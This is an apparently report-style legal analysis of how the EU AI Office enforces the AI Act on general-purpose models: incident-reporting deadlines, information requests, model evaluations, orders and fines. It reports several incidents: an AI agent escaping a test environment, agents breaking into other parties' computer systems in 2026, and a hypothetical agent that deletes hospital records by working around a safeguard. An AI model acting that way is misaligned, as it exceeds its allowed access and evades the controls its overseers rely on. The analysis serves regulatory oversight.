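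Meeting a deadline doesn't fully protect a signatory. The Code's objectives include the caveat that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A company that had all the facts on the first day and waited until the fifteenth, while its model continued to cause harm, could still be accused of undue delay.

Small and medium-sized providers may be exempt from some reporting commitments, according to the recitals in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the Code's text. Commitment 9 itself contains no such exemption, and few small companies are likely to have a model with systemic risk.

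If a provider has not signed, the Commission would have to judge each case on its facts. It would probably want to know when the provider first suspected that its model was involved, what the provider did in the meantime, and whether an earlier warning could have limited the harm.

Article 73, on high-risk systems, sets reporting deadlines in days, but Article 55, on models, does not. A company could fairly read this to mean that lawmakers wanted more flexibility for models, but that reading does not necessarily help it. Without a fixed deadline, the company has no period in which it can safely stay silent, and waiting two days could be undue delay if its model were helping to attack a power grid at the time.

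The Commission could also cite the deadlines in the Code and in Article 73 as evidence of what is reasonable. For cybersecurity breaches, it could also cite the EU's data protection rules, which require companies to report breaches of personal data without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours. A non-signatory that met the Code's deadlines would therefore be in a fairly strong position, while one that took a month to report a death would find the delay hard to justify.

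The Code's numbers will probably remain the main reference for some time. A harmonised standard could replace them, but Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, notes that the European standards bodies are working mainly on high-risk systems.

Outsiders can rarely check whether a company has met a deadline. When OpenAI filed a serious incident report in 2026, neither the company nor the Commission disclosed the filing date, according to Hennis. Only the AI Office could compare that date with the day OpenAI became aware of the incident, and it would depend largely on the company's own records to establish when that was.

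### How Article 73 differs

For the same types of harm, Article 73 sets the same maximum periods as the Code. Freshfields gives them as 15 days in general, 10 days for a death and two days for the most urgent cases. But the two sets of rules differ in several respects:

| | Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Signatories with a model that poses systemic risk | All providers of high-risk AI systems |
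| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding |
| Start of the clock | Awareness of the model's involvement | Awareness of the serious incident |
| Critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 days for a widespread infringement |
| Later reports | Every 4 weeks, then within 60 days of resolution | A complete report, with no fixed date |

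The day counts in Article 73 are outer limits. A provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The reporting period can also start when the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital knows that a diagnostic tool has harmed a patient, the period may already have started for the company that made the tool. Under the Code, only the signatory's own awareness starts the period.

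A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several Member States. A discriminatory recruitment tool used across Europe could therefore require a report within two days under Article 73, whereas the Code would give the provider of the underlying model 15 days.

The Code is stricter than Article 73 on cybersecurity breaches. It is also stricter about follow-up, because Article 73 lets a provider file an incomplete initial report without setting a date for completing it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes the Commission's form for high-risk systems as identifying a specific product by details such as its EU database number, serial or batch number and software version. The Commission's form for models concentrates on the model's part in the events.

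The 2026 simplification law redirected some Article 73 reports from national authorities to the AI Office but left the reporting periods unchanged, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes. The AI Office will therefore receive reports under both sets of deadlines, some from the same companies. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, advises companies subject to both regimes to align their processes where possible. That probably means working to the earlier starting point and the shorter deadline.

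Digital Policy Alert records that Article 73's reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. If that is right, some manufacturers already have to meet these deadlines, two years before the postponed main requirements for their products take effect.

Under Article 73, a provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Commitment 9 does not protect evidence in this way. A signatory of the Code has to describe its response to an incident, but it can change the model first. That may be right if the model is still causing harm, but the version that failed may no longer be running when the AI Office wants to test it.

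## Information requests and model evaluations

A provider writes its incident report within days, largely from records that nobody else holds. The AI Office therefore needs ways to check the report, find out more, and learn of incidents that nobody has reported. Under Articles 89 to 92 of the AI Act, it can monitor providers, take complaints, receive alerts from the Scientific Panel, demand information and test models. A provider that refuses a demand or blocks a test can be fined for that alone.

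### Monitoring, complaints and whistleblowers

Under *Article 89*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office may take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether providers comply with the Act, including whether signatories keep to the Code. The article prescribes no methods, so staff can search the same news coverage and research papers that signatories commit to reviewing. Under the European Commission's *Recital 162*, the Office should also be able to investigate on its own initiative, following the results of its monitoring, or at the request of a national market surveillance authority.

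Public sources only help once somebody has published something. After an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Office has three channels through which people outside a company's management can contact it directly:

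| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream complaints | Companies whose AI systems contain another company's model | Breaches of the model provider's duties, including incident reporting | No |
| Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Breaches by providers of models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises | Yes, if they wish |
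| General Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the Office supervises, but not the duties of model providers | No |

The first channel implements the right to complain in Article 89. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists serious-incident reporting among the duties a complaint can concern. A pharmacy whose dosing assistant gave a dangerous answer could therefore complain that the model's provider never reported the incident. It would have to give its name, explain its reasons and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach.

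The lack of anonymity may discourage such complaints. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, a company defending itself against a complaint can obtain access to the file. The pharmacy would be accusing a supplier its product depends on, and the supplier could find out what the pharmacy had said.

Members of the public have no equivalent channel for models. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties. If a man dies after following a chatbot's advice, his family cannot use the tool to argue that the model's provider should have reported his death under Article 55. If the same company developed the chatbot and its model, the family could complain about the chatbot as an AI system, but that complaint would concern different duties.

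Employees are better placed to reveal an unreported incident, since they may know when the safety team first heard of it and therefore when the report was due. The Commission launched its whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). Contractors, shareholders and board members can use it as well as employees. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox that lets people answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Legal protection against retaliation began only on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), so for the first eight months people who used the tool had to rely mainly on staying anonymous.

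### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. Under *Article 90* of the EU AI Act, the Panel needs reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact point at the provider.

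*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the Panel's members to support an alert, which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. If it asks the Panel for more information, the two weeks start only when the information arrives.

Recital 163, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The Panel can force the Office to make a decision but not to investigate, so the procedure is weaker than that wording suggests. The 2025 regulation does not expressly require the Office to give reasons when it closes an alert, although the Office must give reasons when it refuses a Panel request for information.

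The Panel also depends on the Office for much of its evidence. The Panel's rules do not give it automatic access to incident reports. A member appointed by the Commission to lead a task can ask for a formal information request to a provider, but only with the support of a third of the Panel, or 20 members. The Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and only the lead member and up to two colleagues see the answer. The Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, together provide the Panel's secretariat.

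Panel members can still gather their own material. They cannot have contracts with AI providers that could affect their independence, but they follow the research, and the Panel can hold hearings. It can include anything it finds this way in an alert. Alerts are therefore most useful when outside research suggests a danger that the provider missed or played down in its own reports. According to the European Commission, the Panel had only just held its first meeting when enforcement began.

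### Requests for information

After receiving a report, a complaint or an alert, the AI Office usually questions the provider. Article 91 of the AI Act allows it to demand the documents that providers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

Under the Code, a first incident report only has to describe the available material on the model's involvement. With an information request, the Office can ask for the logs themselves, the results of safety tests before release, and probably the internal messages that show when staff first learned of the incident. Those messages could settle whether the report was late.

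Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office can ask only for what it needs to check compliance, so it could not use Article 91 for general research into how models behave. This limit matters little after an incident, because nearly every relevant question concerns a provider's duty to report, reduce risks or protect its model.

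The Act leaves the length of the deadline to the Commission. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules for evaluations and fines, also covers time limits. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline expires, and the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. An unreadable file counts as not received, but the Commission must tell the sender and allow time to correct the problem.

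The provider or its representative must answer an information request. Lawyers may submit the answer, but the company remains fully responsible for any incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Besides a possible fine, an incomplete answer can lead to further questions from the Office and give it a legal reason to test the model.

Mätzler reports that the Office titled its first requests, sent in August 2026, "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can leave a "simple request" unanswered without being fined. Article 91 has no such category and requires providers to supply whatever information the Commission requests under it.

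Companies that have not signed the Code should expect more information requests and will have to supply more detail, according to the Commission guidelines cited in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). By not signing, Meta may therefore avoid the Code's paperwork but have to answer similar questions later.

Article 91 applies only to the model's provider, which limits its use after an incident. If hackers use a model to break into a bank, the Office cannot use it to question the bank or the company whose product contained the model. The Office would depend on their cooperation, and the provider may know little about the damage. Article 91 also does not let officials search a company's offices. PPC Land reports that the 2026 amendments added powers to inspect and seal, but these appear to concern the AI systems that the Office supervises, not models.

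### When the AI Office can test a model

Documents show only what a company knows and is willing to write down about its model, so the AI Office can also evaluate the model directly. Article 92 of the AI Act permits this on two grounds, and in both cases the Office must first consult the Member States through the AI Board.

- **Compliance:** the Office may test a model to assess whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
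- **Systemic risk:** the Office may test a model with systemic risk to investigate such risks at EU level, "in particular following a qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel.

To use the first ground, the Office would have to send at least one request under Article 91 and find the answer inadequate. An incident report alone is not enough, because the provider files it under Article 55 and it does not count as information gathered under Article 91.

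The second ground does allow the Office to act on an incident report alone, if the report points to a systemic risk. Christoph mentions only a qualified alert as the trigger, and a provider might argue the same in court. But the words "in particular" make an alert the main example, and they would have no purpose if an alert were always necessary. Recital 162 also supports the broader reading, because it lets the Office investigate on its own initiative. The ground covers only models with systemic risk, but only their providers have to report under Article 55 anyway.

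The content of the report is a more serious limit on evaluations. If an AI agent deletes one hospital's records because an administrator gave it the wrong permissions, the harm is serious but may reveal little about risks across the EU. The Office could justify an evaluation much more easily if the agent had deleted the records by working around a safeguard that thousands of companies rely on.

Even then, the Office will probably ask questions first in most cases. Asking takes fewer resources than testing, and testers can use the answers to decide what to look for. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can also rely on the first ground, which leaves the provider less to dispute.

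The duty to consult the Board does not give the Member States a veto, but it could delay an urgent case because Article 92 does not say whether consultation requires a meeting. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet again in early March, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If the Office had to wait for a meeting, an evaluation after a December incident could start almost three months late. A written consultation would avoid this delay, and Article 92 does not rule it out.

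Before requesting access, the Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. Because the dialogue is optional, a provider cannot insist on it to gain time. Under the 2026 regulation, an invitation to a dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine.

### What access means

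Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which software uses a model, or through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. This wording left much for providers and the Commission to disagree about. The Commission published a draft of more detailed rules in March 2026. Uuk (2026) welcomed the draft on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. The final regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission's powers began.

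The regulation lists several kinds of access. It does not explain what each is for, but their uses differ considerably:

| Type of access | What testers could do with it |
|---|---|
| API | Give the model questions and tasks, as a paying customer would |
| Internal access | Try versions that normally only employees can use, for instance without the public product's filters |
| Source code | Read the software that runs and controls the model |
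| Model weights | Run the model on other computers, or fine-tune it to see whether its safeguards survive |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check how the provider runs, monitors and protects the model |
| System state during an interaction | Inspect or change what the system holds in memory partway through a task |

After a cyberattack, for example, testers could use API access to check whether the public version of a model still helps with similar attacks. They would need internal access to find out what the model can do without its filters, and so how much depends on those filters.

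The Commission must choose access that is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. This may include, but is not limited to, everything that the provider's own employees can use. The provider may not impose technical or other restrictions that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, which matters because a thorough test of an AI agent can involve thousands of attempts at the same task.

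The Commission may also order the provider to stop logging the Commission's activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions in its logs might work out what the Office suspected, or train the model to do well on them. The limit is sensible because companies also use logs to detect intruders.

Neither Article 92 nor the 2026 regulation requires a provider to preserve the version of a model involved in an incident, and the Code doesn't either. The Office can probably request access to that version if it still exists, so it would do well to ask about it in its first information request.

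Some critics think that even full access would miss important choices companies make about safety. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluation results are conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. She also notes a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Officials based permanently in a company could see how it makes its decisions, whereas Article 92 provides for tests of a particular model for a stated reason.

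The rest of the 2026 regulation covers proceedings that may end in a fine. A provider has at least 21 days to respond in writing to preliminary findings and can see the Commission's file once it has received them. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, select people from a list drawn up after a public call, or hire contractors through EU procurement. If a Panel member's work on an evaluation could compromise one of their existing Panel tasks, the Commission must reassign that task.

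The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and any contracts the expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments, because some of the people who know most about testing advanced models learned by working for the companies that make them. Such contracts are not an automatic bar, however. A provider can object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

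In 2025 the Office also announced a €9.08 million tender for outside help, split into six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, which arise from how AI and society interact. The sixth pays for software and cloud support to test AI agents.

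FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, says in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it leads the lot on CBRN threats with SecureBio and SaferAI. It is also a subcontractor for the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis Group has announced that it leads the sociotechnical lot, with partners that include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

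The lots on cyber offence and loss of control matter most for the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026, but their winners do not appear to have made similar announcements. The official notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, does not list any winners.

According to the notice, contractors on the five risk lots develop tests that are "private to the Commission", so that companies cannot train their models on the questions. They can carry out complex evaluations on demand, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. They also regularly brief the Office on new developments, including incidents, giving the Office another way to check what companies report.

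For example, SecureBio will supply existing biological tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones to fill gaps, and compare the models' results with those of human experts (SecureBio, 2026). Without that comparison, a high score would be weak evidence that a model gives a would-be attacker knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

The FAR.AI and Technopolis contracts each last about three years. If the others do too, the tender's funding averages about €500,000 per lot per year. That can pay for maintaining a set of tests and the expertise to run them, but not for many large studies with human participants.

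### Access to Claude Mythos

Before August 2026, the AI Office could ask for access to a model but not compel it. Its attempts to examine Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong cyberattack capabilities, took months. At the time, Anthropic had released the model to only a limited number of organisations.

On 6 May 2026, Lucilla Sioli, the Office's director, told a European Parliament committee that talks with Anthropic had not led to access to the model, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. She said the Office had analysed the model and seen "significant capabilities". Without access, the Office presumably relied on what Anthropic and others had disclosed. Around the same time, Anthropic declined to meet members of the Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

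OpenAI took the opposite approach. In the same month, George Osborne, the former UK chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission offering access to a new model that can find weaknesses in computer systems. He said the aim was to help European institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure defend themselves. LaCasse saw this as part of an effort by Anthropic's competitors to present themselves as alternatives. The offer may well have helped defenders, but a regulator that depends on such offers examines the models companies choose to share, on terms they have agreed to.

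Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began. Anthropic agreed to share the model in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The approaching August start of those powers may have helped persuade the company, but the timing alone does not prove it. The agreement did not settle the wider problem of access to models. In late July, The Next Web reported that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some advanced models, and the Commission promised a blueprint for "structured access" as part of its plan on AI and cybersecurity.

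Had the new powers applied during the negotiation, the Commission could have set a deadline, specified the access it needed and fined Anthropic for refusing. It would still have had to consult the Board and show that the investigation met one of the two grounds. Anthropic could have argued that the Act did not yet apply to a model with such a limited release.

### Staff and resources

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, The Next Web reported. The Commission's guidance names four main systemic risks, so that would be nine people per risk if they did nothing else. The same staff would also have to follow new releases from every major developer while investigating incidents.

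Critics had been warning for months that the Office lacked resources. On 18 May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups wrote to the Commission that the Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than four times the figure for July 2026, although the two numbers may not cover the same jobs. LaCasse, citing Politico, writes that some of the Office's own officials also considered it understaffed and thought it lacked the authority within the EU's hierarchy to respond to a major crisis.

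Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team was larger and had years of experience from competition cases when it began. The 2026 simplification law also gave the Office more AI systems to supervise, without setting a budget for the work.

The Commission has responded mainly by adding outside expertise. In its announcement when enforcement began, it pointed to the Scientific Panel and to its Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, whose work includes model testing and evaluation, but gave no staff numbers for the Office. It also called on Member States to provide adequate resources for their own authorities.

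In October 2026, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that critics were still objecting to the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, three organisations that work on AI policy and safety, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders in an open letter to follow up the Commission's information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results.

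Outside experts can provide some of that capacity, but Commission staff still have to draft each information request, justify each demand for access and judge whether the results amount to a breach. The Panel's members are part-time advisers, and contractors can run tests but cannot decide to open a case. With a few dozen people, the Office could probably investigate one or two serious incidents thoroughly, but it would struggle if several companies reported incidents in the same month.

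## Orders, binding commitments and fines

Once the AI Office has a provider's answers or results from its own tests, the Commission can order the provider to act, make the provider's commitments legally binding, or fine it. Article 93 of the AI Act covers orders and commitments, and Article 101 covers fines. The Commission can fine a provider for failing to report an incident, but its power to order the provider to report one is doubtful.

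### Three kinds of order

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may "request" measures from a provider where this is "necessary and appropriate". These requests are effectively orders, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

| What the Commission can order | Does it need an evaluation first? |
|---|---|
| Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | No |
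| Measures to reduce a systemic risk | Yes, and the evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" of such a risk at EU level |
| Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | Not expressly |

The compliance power in Article 93 refers to Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright, the summary of training data and the appointment of an EU representative. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to report incidents. Read literally, Article 93 therefore does not allow the Commission to order a company to file an overdue incident report or to keep better track of incidents. Commentators tend not to discuss this gap. Christoph, for example, describes a general power to make a provider comply with its obligations.

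The Commission could argue for a broader reading, because it has the power to enforce the whole chapter on general-purpose models, including Article 55, and because Recital 164, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, refers to the obligations of model providers in general. But the duties in Article 55 are "in addition to" those in Articles 53 and 54, so the drafters clearly saw them as separate, and a recital cannot create a power. A court would probably follow the literal wording.

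The Commission can get around the problem by sending an information request for everything the missing report should have contained, and it can fine the company for refusing. Article 53 also requires providers to cooperate with the Commission, so a company that refused to discuss an incident might be breaking an article that the compliance power does cover.

### From an incident report to an order

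The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92. In the earlier example, an AI agent deleted a hospital's records by working around a widely used safeguard. The Commission cannot order the provider to fix the safeguard based on the provider's report alone, however alarming it is. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board and evaluate the model. If the results raise a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can then order the fix.

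This seems to apply even if the provider admits the fault in its report. But the Act sets no minimum length for an evaluation, and Article 92 lets the Commission request special access to the model but does not require it to. The Office could probably test the public version as an ordinary customer would, which might take only days. This would work for a flaw that anyone can reproduce, but not for one that appears only in a company's internal version.

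The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is the most severe of the three and has the fewest written conditions. A restriction could limit a model to certain customers. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also covers copies that customers already have. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do all of this by switching off access in the EU. If people have downloaded the model's weights, the company can stop offering them but cannot realistically get them back.

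The law requires an evaluation before the Commission can order mitigation. On paper, the Commission could order a model's withdrawal after an incident report without evaluating the model. But the provider would then argue that a milder measure would have been enough, and without test results the Commission would find it hard to show that withdrawal was "necessary and appropriate". In practice, it would therefore need an evaluation in most cases.

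Urgent cases may be an exception. The 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines allows the European Commission to order interim measures without an evaluation if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and a "prima facie" infringement, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. A serious incident does not in itself mean that the provider broke a rule, so the Commission would have to identify an apparent breach, such as poor risk mitigation under Article 55.

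A provider could also question whether the Commission's power to adopt interim measures is valid. The Act allows the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine, but neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already gives it the power to restrict or withdraw a model, and that an interim measure is only an urgent use of that power. No court has decided the question.

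Under Article 88 of the AI Act (text at activeMind.legal), national authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers where this is necessary and proportionate for their own work, but the Commission does not have to agree. For example, if an authority investigating a faulty medical product traced the problem to the underlying model, it could ask the Commission to order changes to the model.

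### How a promise becomes binding

Before ordering anything, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during this dialogue to take measures against such a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

After the hospital incident, for example, the provider might offer to stop its agent from deleting records unless a person confirms the command. Article 93 does not require an evaluation before the Commission accepts such an offer, so a binding commitment could be in place much sooner than an order. But the Commission would know less about whether the fix works.

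Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law. He warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation. A commitment to "strengthen safeguards" would be almost impossible to enforce, whereas the Commission could easily check whether a provider requires a person to confirm every deletion.

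It is not entirely clear whether the Commission can fine a provider that breaks its commitment. It can fine a provider for ignoring "a measure requested under Article 93", but the provider offers a commitment without the Commission requesting it. The 2026 regulation refers to measures "requested" under the paragraph on commitments, which suggests that the Commission thinks it can fine providers for breaking them. But the Commission cannot add to the Act's list of punishable failures through its own regulation. The regulation does allow it to reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the measures prove ineffective, if the Commission relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. The safest course after a broken commitment would be to evaluate the model and order the measure the provider had promised.

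### Which failures can lead to a fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four failures for which the Commission can fine a model provider that acted intentionally or negligently:

- infringing "the relevant provisions" of the Act
- not complying with an information request, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- not carrying out a measure requested under Article 93
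- not giving the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

The maximum fine for each is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider can be fined as much for obstructing an investigation as for the breach under investigation.

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine for obstruction, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, if a provider refuses information or access. Article 101 contains no such limit. The figures appear to come from Article 99. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows that they apply to misleading information given to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that certify products.

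The following table shows the correct maximum for companies of different sizes.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

For the company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the fixed amount of €15 million applies. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, so the percentage applies. If the lower limit of 1% were correct, the larger company would risk a fine of at most €200 million for refusing to let the Office test its model, a third of the actual maximum.

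Article 99 caps fines for small companies at the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. Article 101 has no such rule, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory face a fine larger than its annual income. But the Act requires fines to be proportionate, which makes this unlikely.

The Act leaves at least three questions about the maximum open:

- **Which year counts.** In competition law, the relevant year is the one before the Commission's decision. If the same applies here, a company whose turnover grows from €10 billion to €20 billion during an investigation would see its maximum rise from €300 million to €600 million.
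- **Whose turnover counts.** Article 99, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", which in competition law can mean a whole corporate group. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover. The difference could be very large for a small AI company with a wealthy parent.
- **Whether the maximum applies to each failure.** If a company with €20 billion in turnover both hid an incident and blocked an evaluation, its total exposure could be €600 million or €1.2 billion, depending on the answer.

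### How the Commission sets the amount

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, whether the fine is proportionate and appropriate, and any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. The Act does not include a formula, so the maximum is a poor guide to the size of a typical fine.

Article 101 also mentions a "periodic penalty payment", which grows each day until a company complies, but the paragraph that gives the Commission its powers mentions only fines. The Commission may therefore be unable to impose a daily penalty on a company that keeps refusing access, and would have to use the duration of the refusal to justify a larger fine.

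### Late, missing and misleading reports

The Commission can fine a provider for failing to report a serious incident, even if it has never sent the provider an order or evaluated its model. The legal basis is the first item in Article 101, which covers infringements of the Act's "relevant provisions". The Act does not list these provisions, but they almost certainly include Article 55, which contains the main duties of providers of the most advanced models. artificialintelligenceact.eu includes incident reporting among the duties the Commission enforces, and describes the power to fine as "free-standing".

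The Commission would have to show that an event met the definition of a serious incident, that the provider had a duty to report it, and that the failure to report was at least negligent. A provider that had no way of knowing about an incident would have a good defence, but one that never looked for incidents would not, because Article 55 also requires providers to keep track of them.

Missing a deadline in the Code of Practice is not itself a ground for a fine. But it would suggest that the delay was "undue", and it would be evidence of negligence, because a signatory cannot easily claim that it did not know when a report was due. Signing the Code might still reduce the fine, but probably not by much if the company broke the commitment at issue.

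The length of the delay would matter a great deal. If a signatory reported a cybersecurity breach on day seven instead of day five and the delay harmed no one, the Commission would probably just raise the matter with the company, since it is never obliged to fine anyone. If the company stayed silent for two months while other hospitals kept using the faulty agent, the gravity and duration of the reporting failure would both support a substantial fine.

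A company that reports on time can still get into trouble if the report is false. The ban on "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" appears beside the rule on information requests, so it is unclear whether it also covers incident reports. The Commission could avoid this uncertainty by treating a misleading report as a breach of Article 55, or by asking the same questions in a formal request. A company that openly marks the gaps in an early report, as the Code allows, should be safe.

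The European Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. A company therefore probably cannot escape a fine by keeping an incident secret until the period has passed. Formal steps can restart the period, but it cannot normally exceed ten years in total. The Commission probably cannot fine a company for a delay that ended before its powers began on 2 August 2026, but it could argue that a report still missing after that date is a continuing breach.

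### The provider's rights

Providers have different procedural rights for orders and fines. For orders, Article 94 of the Act gives them the rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must state its exact grounds, explain how the provider can challenge the measure, and normally allow at least ten working days for a response. In urgent cases it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

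Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. The 2026 regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, which companies can request in competition cases.

The provider can see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider named in advance can see the full documents, and they may not show them to the provider. This protects companies that supplied evidence, but it makes it harder for the provider's own engineers to check the technical claims. The internal documents of the Commission and the Scientific Panel stay confidential, except where the Commission needs them to prove an infringement.

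If a case began with a complaint from a company that uses the model, the Commission must let that company comment before it closes the case without a fine.

### Review by the EU courts

A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over these decisions. This means the judges can decide the right amount for themselves and cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Cases brought by companies start in the General Court, the lower of the Court's two branches.

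Article 101 gives the court this special power only over fines. A provider that wants to overturn an order to change or withdraw its model must bring an ordinary action for annulment, normally within two months. The court can annul an unlawful order but cannot replace it with its own. The action does not automatically suspend the order, so a company told to withdraw its model would have to do so while the case continued, unless the court granted a temporary suspension.

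## The incidents of 2026 and the AI Office's response

Between July and September 2026, four cases became public in which AI agents had broken into, or made unplanned use of, other parties' computer systems. Three involved OpenAI's agents and one involved Anthropic's. Two became public in the fortnight before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and the other two afterwards.

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told the AI Office | Formal report? | When the public learned |
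|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | By 22 July | Before its public announcement | Apparently yes | By 22 July |
| Three outside companies (Anthropic) | Before 30 July | By 30 July | Before its public announcement | Unclear | 30 July |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | Weeks before 5 September | Unclear | Accounts conflict | Late August |
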